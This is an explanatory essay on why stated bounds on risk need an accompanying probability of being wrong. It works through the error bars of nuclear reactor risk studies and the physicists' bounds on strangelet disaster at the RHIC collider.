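# Asking how likely a stated bound on risk is to be wrong

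## What a bound on risk says and how it can be wrong

People who assess dangerous technologies often state a risk as a bound. An engineer writes that a shutdown system will fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 occasions when a plant needs it; a food regulator puts the risk from a daily dose below some small figure; an AI developer calls the risk from a new model very low. These statements often don't include the probability that the bound is wrong. Engineers, statisticians and regulators have disagreed since at least the 1970s about whether a decision-maker needs that probability and whether anyone can supply it.

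Suppose two assessors examine the same shutdown system, and both report that its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when it is needed, is below 1 in 1,000. One is 99.99% sure of this and the other is 80% sure, but neither writes that down, so a plant manager who reads both reports can't tell the difference. Both assessors think the failure probability is about 1 in 2,000 if the bound holds and about 1 in 10 if it does not. Averaging over the two possibilities, the first should expect a failure about once in 2,000 demands (0.9999 × 0.0005 + 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00051), and the second about once in 50 (0.8 × 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0204). The second assessor's expected failure rate is about forty times the first's and twenty times the bound they both reported.

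Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argued from a claim of this form that safety engineers should state how sure they are. Their calculations do not need a guess as bad as 1 in 10. They modelled several assessors who all think 0.003 the most likely failure probability but whose beliefs spread more or less widely around it, with a long tail towards high values. For an assessor with a fairly narrow spread the average came to 0.004. For the widest spread it came to 0.01, although that assessor still gave the system about two chances in three of being better than 0.01. (They also work out the worst case, in which a wrong bound means certain failure.)

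An *interval bound* is a statement that a risk lies between two values or, in the one-sided form that both assessors chose, below one value. It is a *bare bound* if its author doesn't say how likely it is to be wrong. The *miss probability* is the probability that the true value lies outside the interval. It is 0.01% for one assessor and 20% for the other. Engineers who write about software call this probability "doubt" and one minus it "confidence". The average in the example is the *expected risk*, the mean of the possible values of a risk, each weighted by its probability. It is also the assessor's probability that the system will fail on the next demand, so it is the natural figure to use in a calculation for the whole plant.

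In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding paper of the field, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued that a single number, such as an average, is not enough to convey a risk, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They wanted the full distribution of possible outcomes reported. Whether one prefers an average or the full distribution, a bound alone leaves out information the reader could use.

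### Chance in the world and doubt about it

The example contains two kinds of probability. The 1 in 1,000 is a claim about the system, that over a very long run it would fail on fewer than one in every thousand demands. The 80% is about what the assessor knows. The usual names are *aleatory* uncertainty, for randomness in the thing itself, and *epistemic* uncertainty, for gaps in knowledge. More data can reduce doubt about an estimate of how much a system varies, but the variability itself remains, as *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) points out.

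The distinction also applies to software. Bloomfield and his co-authors recall that some experts in the 1970s called the reliability of a program meaningless, because a program that fails on a given input will fail on that input every time. The answer that prevailed was that nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause failure, or when they will turn up in use. So the program has a failure frequency in operation, and an assessor can be more or less sure what it is.

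Kaplan and Garrick call the outcome of repeated trials, even imagined ones, a "frequency", and reserve "probability" for a state of knowledge. The probability of heads on the next toss of a coin is a single number, whereas a person's estimate of the share of heads in 10,000 tosses is a curve, higher over the shares that seem likelier. The mean of the curve equals the single number, but nobody can recover the curve from the mean. A bound marks a point along such a curve, and readers can't tell how much of the curve lies beyond that point unless the assessor also states the bound's miss probability.

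Some theorists deny that chance exists in the world at all. The best known is the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, for whom every probability was somebody's degree of belief. The distinction survives his view in a changed form. As *It's all in your head* (2026) sets out, he proved that a person who knows only the long-run frequency of an outcome, and who treats the repeated trials as interchangeable, must give the next trial a probability equal to that frequency. The frequency is then just another unknown quantity, like a length, and people can be unsure of it. (Whether one can sensibly attach a probability to another probability, where no frequency stands behind it, is a harder matter.)

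### Width against error

Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so an assessor who reports only that a risk is somewhere in that interval can't be wrong, but she also tells readers nothing about the risk. To be informative, she has to exclude some values, and unless she can rule those values out for certain, her bound has some chance of being wrong.

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, measured this trade-off using questions with known answers. They asked 44 students at the University of Chicago 42 general-knowledge questions. Each question came with a set of scales, ranging from a single interval that covered the whole range to very fine steps, and the students picked a scale and marked one interval on it. The *hit rate*, the share of intervals that contain the true value, was necessarily 100% on the coarsest scale. It would have been 67% if the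 students had put their best guesses on the next scale down for every question, and 5% if they had used the finest scale.

The students instead chose coarse scales where they knew little and fine ones where they knew more, so their hit rates stayed between 37% and 56% on every scale below the top one. The width of an interval therefore gave some indication of how unsure they were, but not of how often the intervals missed, which was about half the time. A stated probability can also be a poor guide to how often intervals miss. In an older experiment that Yaniv and Foster describe, students gave intervals that they were supposed to be 98% sure of, and 42% of the intervals missed. Those students were badly *calibrated*, meaning that their stated probabilities did not match the observed frequencies.

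Readers can push assessors towards narrow intervals. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster had people rank competing estimates, including two for the number of member countries of the United Nations in 1987. Told that the right answer was 159, 90% of respondents still preferred "140–150" to "50–300", though only the wider range contained it. Estimators get credit for precision immediately but are penalized for error only when the truth comes out, which may never happen for a very rare accident. Readers may also push assessors towards wide intervals. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) starts from the conjecture that people see a value just outside an interval as different in kind from one just inside. If so, a forecaster could look more correct merely by widening the range.

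A risk assessor can state a tighter bound with less confidence or a looser bound with more. For example, "below 1 in 1,000" with 80% confidence and "below 1 in 20" with 99% confidence can both be honest summaries of the same belief. If the assessor gives only the bound, readers cannot tell how much confidence the assessor gave up to make it tighter.

### Three senses of "wrong"

In the plainest sense, a bound is wrong if the true frequency lies outside it. The miss probability is the chance of this kind of error, and testing can check for it where many trials can be run. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that handles 4,602 demands without a failure. A program with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per demand would pass that test only about 1% of the time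 (0.999^4602 ≈ 0.01). If the assessor began by treating every failure probability as equally likely, she can now be 99% confident that the true one is below 1 in 1,000. Further failure-free demands would raise her confidence. This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure.

She could still be unlucky. A program that fails once in 500 demands will pass the same test about one time in 10,000. If that happens, the true failure frequency is outside her bound, even though nobody has made a mistake and any colleague with the same test record would have given the same bound.

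Such a check is impractical for very small risks. Bishop and colleagues mention a requirement that certain flight-critical electronics fail at most once in a billion hours, and a figure of once in a trillion hours for railway signalling. At one failure per billion hours, a single unit would run for about 114,000 years on average before failing. A one-off event has no repeated trials, except imagined ones. A single accident counts against a small bound but doesn't refute it. In these cases people can check the source of the bound instead, by collecting many bounds from the same assessor or method on matters where the truth does come out and counting how many held. How far that record carries over to questions that can't be checked is open to dispute.

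A bound can also be wrong in the sense that the argument behind it is flawed, whether or not the true value lies inside the bound. Similarly, programmers used a standard Java search routine for nine years before one of them found a bug in it. Nearly all its answers had been right because the bug affected only very large lists.

That example comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who worked out what hidden flaws do to very low estimates. Imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. The report gives P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound, while the reader wants P(X):

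P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, then P(X) is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues grant that, for ordinary probabilities, a flaw could as easily mean that the true risk is lower. But there is hardly any room below one in a billion, so practically any other value would be higher.

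Their evidence on how often arguments fail is indirect. They cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing, which estimates that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that top journals get. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious error, because a flawed paper may never be retracted. They also acknowledge that the hard sciences may do better than biomedicine, so the figure shows only that a failure rate of one in a thousand is not overly pessimistic.

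The same rule gives the chance of a miss when the argument for a bound may be flawed. Suppose an argument, if sound, gives 99% confidence in a bound, but has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and half of all such flaws would put the true value outside the bound. The chance of a miss is then 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 3.5% instead of 1%. Reviewers can show that an argument fails by finding a serious flaw, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the argument is sound. An author can allow for errors in parts of her argument, but she cannot fully allow for an error in the whole, because that would take a further argument, which might also be flawed.

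In the third sense, a bound is wrong if a better-informed assessor would give a value outside it. The European Food Safety Authority's 2018 *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* describes a similar idea. When experts give only a range for a probability, such as "less than 5%", they mean that their figure would fall in that range if they took more time to specify it. The third sense considers what they would say with more evidence, as well as more time. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have said there was no risk in reaching into his mailbox, because he didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. Anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed, yet they could both have reasoned correctly from what they knew.

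An organisation can check a bound in this sense by commissioning the fuller assessment and comparing its result with the bound. This tests whether the bound correctly predicts what assessors will conclude, but their conclusion may itself be wrong about the risk. The result may also depend on who does the assessment. Kaplan and Garrick, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, hold that two rational people with the same total information must arrive at the same probabilities, so the choice of assessor should make no difference. If probability is personal, as de Finetti held, two assessors can read the same file and reach different probabilities without either being at fault.

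### Three answers

One view is that a decision-maker should not use a bound on risk until somebody states how likely the bound is to be wrong. The physicist Lisa Randall once remarked that a prediction of low risk means nothing if the uncertainties in its assumptions are much larger, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies her remark to safety assessments of physics experiments. A draft of EFSA's guidance said more generally that the main things decision-makers need to know about uncertainty are the range of possible answers and how likely they are. The example of the two assessors at the start supports this view, since a manager who cannot tell them apart may accept a risk forty times the one she thinks she is accepting.

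Others hold that a bound can be enough without a stated probability that it is wrong. A rule may attach a fixed action to a figure, so that an official needs to know only which side of the line a product falls on. Or the bound may come from a procedure whose known record can take the place of that probability. EFSA accepts quick calculations from deliberately cautious assumptions only if someone has defined how cautious the result must be and someone has shown that the procedure is that cautious. A reader of the bound may not know whether anyone has done this work. Drawing on the licensing of a British reactor, Bishop and colleagues also ask whether a regulator who is "sufficiently confident" of 1 in 1,000 may treat the number as true from then on, and how she should account for the other 1% if she is 99% confident.

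The remaining answer is that the question itself is faulty. Kaplan and Garrick observed that whenever an analyst presents a curve of risks, someone asks how confident he is in it. But the curve already expresses his confidence, and they wrote that asking how confident he is in his confidence seems "undefined and unanswerable" in that form. They thought there was a valid idea behind the question, and made it answerable by imagining the same course of action repeated many times and assigning the probability to the resulting frequency. A sceptic can reply that for some risks nobody can say what repeating the action would mean.

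A milder version of this answer is that the miss probability is well defined but nobody can obtain it. Bishop and colleagues, who want such numbers, say that experts find it hard to give even one or two points on the probability distribution that describes their beliefs. Ord and colleagues do not expect anyone to obtain an accurate probability that an argument is flawed. They think a crude estimate is enough to change how a reader should view a very small risk, but a sceptic will still ask how likely that estimate is to be wrong.

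## Error bounds on the frequency of reactor accidents

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked experts how likely the worst kind of reactor accident was, in which the cooling water is suddenly lost and then both the emergency cooling and the building meant to contain the radioactivity fail. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that they estimated about one in a million per *reactor-year* (one reactor running for one year). The Commission admitted that no one "knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

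In 1972 the Commission started a three-year project to calculate the risk instead. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it, and the results appeared as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team put the frequency of a *core melt*, in which the fuel overheats until it melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors expected in the United States by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team said its probabilities might be off by roughly a factor of 5 in either direction, which put the frequency between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

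### Where the factor of five came from

American commercial reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt, so the team had none to count. Instead it listed the chains of failures that could end in a melt and multiplied the probabilities along each chain. An *event tree* starts from a mishap and traces what could follow. A *fault tree* starts from the failure of a system and works back to the parts whose failure would cause it.

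One chain of failures in a pressurised-water reactor begins when the plant loses grid power, which experience suggested would happen about once in five years. The backup pumps that feed water to the steam generators then fail with probability 0.00015, and grid power does not return within about an hour with probability 0.2. The estimated frequency of this chain is therefore 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2, or 6 in a million per year.

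Each of those inputs was uncertain, so the team gave it a probability distribution. A computer drew a value at random from every distribution, combined the values into a total and repeated this many times (the Monte Carlo method). The middle result is the median, and the error bars on the releases of radioactivity mark 90% limits. For melts that begin with a break in a small pipe, up to two inches across, the error band was about a factor of 3. For breaks of two to six inches it was about a factor of 10, mainly because nobody knew very well how often those larger pipes break.

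If the overall factor of 5 also marks 90% limits, the study gave an interval with a 10% chance of missing the true frequency, including a 5% chance that the true frequency is above the upper limit. The later dispute was largely about whether that 10% was believable.

### What the spread does to the average

Nearly all the team's distributions were *lognormal*, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suits errors that people express as factors, since being five times too high is then as likely as being five times too low. But the distribution of the quantity itself is lopsided. A frequency of 1 in 20,000 can't fall by more than 1 in 20,000 but can rise by much more, so the mean lies above the median.

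If the median is m and the 95th percentile is k times m, then

σ = ln(k) / 1.645 and mean = m × exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations above the centre at which a bell curve has 5% left. For the Reactor Safety Study m is 5 in 100,000 and k is 5. That makes σ about 0.98 and the mean about 8 in 100,000.

Suppose instead that the correct spread is a factor of 30, a figure chosen only for illustration. The median does not change, but σ rises to 2.07 and the mean rises fivefold to about 4 in 10,000, which is above the study's upper bound of 1 in 4,000. The chance that the true frequency exceeds that bound rises from 5% to about 22%. An official with no reason to think the central estimate too low can therefore still badly underestimate the expected number of accidents if the error bars are too narrow.

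### The Lewis review

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the study when it replaced the old Commission as regulator in 1975, set up a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group included past critics and past defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, supported the method and thought the regulator should use it more. But they could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and were certain that its error bounds were too narrow. They thought a factor of 5 was too small, but said they could not produce a better number in the time they had.

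The group could be sure that the estimate was less certain than stated without knowing whether it was too high or too low, because it had found errors in both directions and did not know their sizes. The study team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, although operators did so when fire damaged the cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. It had also used cautious regulatory assumptions in what was meant to be a realistic estimate. Both errors would make the estimate too high. But the team might also have missed some chains of failure, and it had dealt badly with *common-cause failures*, in which one event disables several parts at once. These errors would make the estimate too low.

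The clearest case concerned the control rods that shut down a boiling-water reactor. The team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. If rods fail independently, the probability is that figure cubed, or 1 in a trillion. If the other two also fail in 1% of the cases where one fails, the probability is 1 in a million. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product, which gives 1 in a billion.

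Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". They said the lower bound was absurdly low and there was no reason to think the truth lay midway between the two bounds on a logarithmic scale. A plain average of the two bounds gives about 1 in 2 million, 500 times the team's answer. Taking the square root also hid the uncertainty, because the final error bars did not account for the six orders of magnitude between the bounds.

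One related figure in the study, the probability that the whole shutdown system fails, could be compared with operating data. Operators of an American-designed reactor in Germany had found the system out of action during a test, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. If tests are monthly, a fault lasts two weeks on average before anyone finds it, so the system would be unavailable about 6 in every 100,000 times a plant needed it, four to five times the study's estimate. One event is weak evidence, but a discrepancy of that size would be almost as large as the factor of 5 for that system.

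A lesser complaint was that the team had examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 more without widening the error bars, though many of the others lacked an automatic pump trip that cut one accident's calculated probability tenfold. Another was that it had sometimes derived a whole distribution from a few data points. The review group thought the lognormal curves themselves would rarely cause errors of more than a factor of two or three. It defended the use of experts' subjective probabilities, except where nobody had relevant experience, as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel.

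The group did not think it mattered much that the study reported medians instead of means, provided they were clearly labeled, since a reader who knows the spread can convert one into the other. But the spread was in dispute, and a reader who assumes a factor of 5 gets a mean one-fifth as large as one who assumes a factor of 30.

The members disagreed about how complete the study was. Since 1975 nobody had found a new chain of failures that would double the study's total, and some members concluded that the missing chains could add at most a small multiple of that total. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that any such analysis could show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than the limit set by experience, which was then several hundred reactor-years without a melt.

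When data were scarce, the group preferred that analysts give bounds on a failure probability instead of a single number, so long as the bounds were narrow enough to be useful and the analysts carried the uncertainties through to the end of the calculation. It did not say how analysts should estimate how likely such bounds were to be wrong.

Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, in *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen himself agreed the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. The regulator then withdrew its support for the study's summary and, in a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, said it did "not regard as reliable" the numerical estimate of overall risk.

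The nuclear industry's analysts accepted much of this. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, found that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13 and that its mean was most likely 12 times too high. If the distribution is still lognormal, these corrections together lower the 95th percentile from 25 in 100,000 to about 2 or 3 in 100,000, whether the 13 applies to each side of the interval or to its whole width. So error bars can be much too narrow even when the upper bound is high enough. A reader of the Lewis review couldn't tell whether that was the case here, because the Lewis group did not know where the centre should be.

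### Showing the doubt separately

In 1981 Kaplan and Garrick published a format called "probability of frequency" that shows this kind of doubt. For each chain of events, the analyst states what happens, how bad it would be and a probability curve for how often it happens. Adding up the chains gives a family of risk curves. Each curve shows the frequency of accidents of at least a given severity, and is labelled with the analyst's probability that the true frequency lies below it.

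The Reactor Safety Study's figures give a crude version of these curves. The estimated frequency of an accident that soon kills 100 or more people was about 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, which is a point on the 50% curve. The upper limit is 5 times as high, so the 95% curve passes through 1 in 2 million for the same number of deaths. The curves show how much higher the frequency might be at each level of damage, and how likely the analyst thinks that is.

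Kaplan and Garrick also answered the objection that a list of possible accidents may be incomplete. An analyst can add a final category, "everything else", and give it a frequency curve too, using the fact that no such accident has yet happened. This makes the list logically complete, but the curve for "everything else" is still hard to draw, and von Hippel's doubt fully applies to it.

In 1996 the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell published a scale of six levels for treating uncertainty, with this format, a family of risk curves, at the top. At the lowest level an analyst only identifies a hazard. The levels between are a worst case, a "plausible upper bound", a best estimate and a single risk curve. She objected to plausible upper bounds because analysts reach them by combining cautious assumptions, and nobody can say afterwards how cautious the result is. Comparing two such bounds is therefore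 unsafe, because the risk with the higher bound may be the smaller one. She did not want every problem treated at the top level, since knowing that the worst case is harmless, or cheap to prevent, may be enough to make a decision.

### Asking the experts formally

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and came out in final form in 1990. The Commission had the April 1989 draft peer-reviewed before relying on it. This answered one of the Lewis group's sharper complaints, that the 1975 study's peer review had been inadequate and its calculations almost impossible to follow. According to the Commission's summary of those complaints, the 1975 team had ignored or evaded some cogent criticisms.

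The main change in how the study obtained its error bounds was formal expert elicitation. Where data were scarce and the answer mattered, the analysts chose panels of specialists, trained them in stating probabilities and had them discuss the evidence. They then interviewed each expert separately for a full distribution, and averaged the distributions with equal weights. Averaging in this way keeps disagreement in the result. If one expert puts a pressure at which a building bursts far above another's, the combined curve covers both. The square-root rule would have reported a point in between. (Whether experts' own distributions are wide enough is a separate matter, and experiments on overprecision suggest that often they are not.)

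One of the five plants was Surry in Virginia, the pressurised-water reactor that Rasmussen's team had examined. For accidents that begin inside the plant, the 1990 study gave it a median frequency of core damage of 2.3 in 100,000 per year, a mean of 4.0 in 100,000 and a 95th percentile of 13 in 100,000. (*Core damage* is a slightly wider category than melting.) The 95th percentile is just under six times the median, a factor hardly larger than the one that Lewis and colleagues had called too small. The factor may have stayed small because fifteen years of work had reduced the uncertainty, or because elicitation covers only the questions that analysts think to ask.

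The study's own account of what had changed contains evidence for the less comfortable explanation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that since 1975 analysts and operators had discovered new types of failure, including leaks past the seals of the reactor's coolant pumps and unexpected dependencies between systems. They had also discovered new ways to recover from an accident. The report warned readers to treat core damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000 per year with caution because of remaining uncertainties. In effect, the method cannot support estimates below that level, whatever their error bars.

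### The accident record

Testing these frequencies against events requires deciding which reactors to count. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the 1975 study with three sets of experience: American commercial reactors, all the world's light-water power reactors, and those plus the US Navy's reactors. It concluded from the expected growth in experience that the core-melt figure could not be too low, and that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated".

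The operating record at the time was too short to show by itself whether the study's upper bound on the frequency of core melts, 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, was right. The Lewis group counted about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors and about 2,000 for Navy reactors, though it questioned whether the Navy's experience was relevant. If the true frequency were equal to the upper bound, the chance of seeing no melt in 2,300 reactor-years would still be more than half. Ruling out that frequency with 95% confidence would take about 12,000 reactor-years without a melt.

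Even a short record is evidence against very high frequencies. With a factor of 30, nearly a third of the mean comes from the small chance that melts are more frequent than 1 in 100 reactor-years, and 300 reactor-years without a melt make that hard to believe. If all the reactors are assumed to share one frequency, updating the distribution by Bayes' rule cuts the mean from 4.2 to about 1.8 in 10,000, which is still more than twice the mean implied by the study's own error bars.

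In March 1979, about six months after the Lewis group reported, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling and part of the core melted. If the world's light-water reactors had run for roughly 659 reactor-years by then, the study's distribution gave about a 5% chance of at least one melt in that time. Error bars of a factor of 30 around the same median would have given about 12%. The accident is evidence for the wider error bars, but only weak evidence because it is a single event.

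By the time of the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Whether the 1975 upper bound of 1 in 4,000 survives depends on how one counts:

| What is counted | Melts or accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three at Fukushima | 5 | about 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Accidents worldwide, with Fukushima as one | 3 | about 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 |
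| United States only, to the present | 1 | about 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

Only the first row is outside the interval, and every row is well above the central estimate of 1 in 20,000. The last row is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one event in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 at 95% confidence.

Defenders of the calculated frequencies object to any pooling. The 1975 study did not cover the design of the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl. Owners also change their plants as they learn. By 1978 they had dealt with the valve fault that contributed most to the melt frequency of the study's pressurised-water reactor. A count going back to the 1970s therefore includes plants that no longer exist in that form, and a modern plant could be much safer than the average suggests.

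That is a fair objection to using the average as a forecast for a new reactor, but a weaker defence of the old error bounds, which were about the plants of their day. It also doesn't account for how Fukushima happened, where three boiling-water reactors melted down after a tsunami flooded the site. Rasmussen's team had considered tidal waves, earthquakes and floods, and expected them to add little to the risk. The Lewis group was not convinced that the team had been right to dismiss earthquakes and fires. An average over old and new plants can mislead, but it includes kinds of accident that the analysts of the time had set aside.

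### Means and layers of defence

American regulators now use these distributions without relying on them alone. One of the safety goals they adopted in 1986 is that, for people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For convenience, staff often compare the plant's core damage frequency with 1 in 10,000 per year instead. They use the mean in both cases. The Commission said it chose means because they fit ordinary cost-benefit practice and are the right quantity for comparing risks of death.

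Using the mean also counts uncertainty against a plant. The mean of a lognormal distribution is at about the 69th percentile with a factor of 5 and about the 85th with a factor of 30. The median of 5 in 100,000 would pass a limit of 1 in 10,000 in both cases. The mean would pass with a factor of 5, but with a factor of 30 it would be four times the limit. An analyst who honestly reports a wide spread therefore gets a worse result than one who understates it, so the regulator has good reason to examine the spread itself.

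The mean reflects only some kinds of uncertainty, however. Regulatory Guide 1.174, the regulator's guidance on changes to a plant's licence, last revised in 2018, separates uncertainty about the inputs from uncertainty about the model and about what the model leaves out. Analysts can carry uncertainty about the inputs through the calculation. They mostly handle the other kinds by testing different assumptions, arguing that the omission is small or restricting what the plant may do. The guide generally allows a change that raises the mean core damage frequency by less than 1 in a million per year, and allows up to ten times that if the plant's total is below about 1 in 10,000 per year. But the owner must also show that the plant keeps its safety margins and its *defence in depth*, the independent layers of protection that should still work if one layer fails or the analysis of it is wrong.

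The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this combination of probabilities and engineering judgement "risk-informed" regulation. Critics doubt that the probabilities are good enough even for that use. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objects that risk assessments assume plants always obey the safety rules, though owners report more than a thousand violations a year. It also objects that the assessments treat pressure vessels as unable to fail, though embrittlement forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close. The second objection is overstated for the 1975 study, which gave a vessel rupture a probability of 1 in 10 million per year. But the Lewis group had singled out that figure as resting on no experience, and sampling from the distribution around it could not show whether it was wrong.

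## Bounds on the risk of disaster from particle colliders

People who bound the frequency of reactor accidents can compare their figures with an accident record, however short. Nobody can do that for an experiment that might destroy the Earth, because no one would survive to record the accident. Physicists nevertheless published several bounds on this risk in 1999 and 2000 for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island that smashes gold nuclei together.

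In *The Black Hole Case*, the legal scholar Johnson (2009) traces the scare to a July 1999 letter in *Scientific American*, in which a reader asked whether RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that the machine might produce "strangelets". He thought a strangelet disaster implausible too. The press covered the story anyway, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

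A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A dangerous one would attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole planet. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argue in the revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, that this could happen only if strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough, those lumps carry a negative charge, and a collision can make them. The four physicists thought each condition unlikely. A model fitted to earlier experiments gave a chance of about 2 in 10^35 that RHIC would ever make one typical dangerous strangelet.

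### Bounds from the Moon and from exploding stars

The physicists also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei, which have struck the Moon for about five billion years without turning it into strange matter. Suppose each collision has a probability p of making a dangerous strangelet, and N comparable collisions have happened on the Moon. If p were much larger than 1/N, the Moon would almost certainly have been destroyed. RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so its total risk should be below about 2 × 10^11 / N.

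For iron-iron collisions at RHIC's energy, N is about 2 × 10^22, which gives a bound of 1 in 100 billion. But a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and probably break up in the lunar rock, whereas one made at RHIC could be nearly at rest. Allowing for this weakens the bound about a millionfold, to 1 in 100,000.

The answer also depends on which natural collisions resemble RHIC's. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) worked out the bounds that both versions of the report imply for a ten-year run. The last column shows the revised bound multiplied by a world population of six billion.

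| Collisions taken to resemble RHIC's | Bound, 1999 version | Bound, revised version | Expected deaths at the revised bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at an older accelerator's energy | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold on iron, at the older energy | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

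If only very heavy nuclei at RHIC's own energy count, the Moon gives no bound at all.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, derived a separate bound in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* They assumed the worst case, in which every strangelet made on the Moon breaks up, and considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space instead. Some strangelets made there would slow down, drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and the theorists used that rate to put the ten-year risk of a rapid catastrophe at RHIC below 1 in 50 million.

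### The comfortable margin

In the 1999 version, the Brookhaven authors wrote that the two weaker lunar bounds, one of which was 1 in 10,000, still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent replied that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure for the risk of destroying the Earth. Multiplied by the world's population, it comes to 600,000 expected deaths. Even the much smaller supernova bound comes to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that RHIC would have been approved if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people.

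De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population. His objection has some merit, since a bound is not an estimate, and Kent himself says that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. But the physicists had claimed that the bounds alone were reassuring enough. Kent argues that the way to test that claim is to ask whether one would run the experiment if the risk were known to equal the bound. His criticism therefore leaves open whether the theoretical arguments were sufficient by themselves.

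The CERN theorists had also written that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is 50 million runs of ten years. If each run had a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth, the chance of this happening at some point would be about 63%.

Kent compared the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which allowed an annual risk of at most about one in a million for an event that might kill five people. Scaling that standard to everyone alive gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 per year. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN preferred to compare the risk with the chance of a large asteroid impact, roughly one in a billion per year. The supernova bound nearly meets that standard. Kent did not think that an existing danger could justify adding an easily avoidable one.

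After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues tightened their calculations tenfold and removed the reassuring phrases. They now declined to say what upper limit would be acceptable and rested their case on theory. Kent considered this adequate as science. But he understood that the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the strength of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

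### How sure anyone was of the bounds

None of these bounds came with a miss probability. In a note added in 2015, Kent calculated the strength of the lunar evidence. The Brookhaven figures assume a strangelet probability at which the Moon would have suffered, on average, one disaster in its lifetime. The chance of no disasters would then be e^−1, or 37%, so the Moon's survival is hardly surprising even if the risk is as high as the bound. To rule out a risk with 95% confidence, the expected number of disasters would have to be about three rather than one, which makes every lunar bound three times as large.

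Kent guessed that this was why the authors were so comfortable. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster, but not a risk of 1 in 10,000, because at that risk cosmic rays would have made only one dangerous strangelet there.

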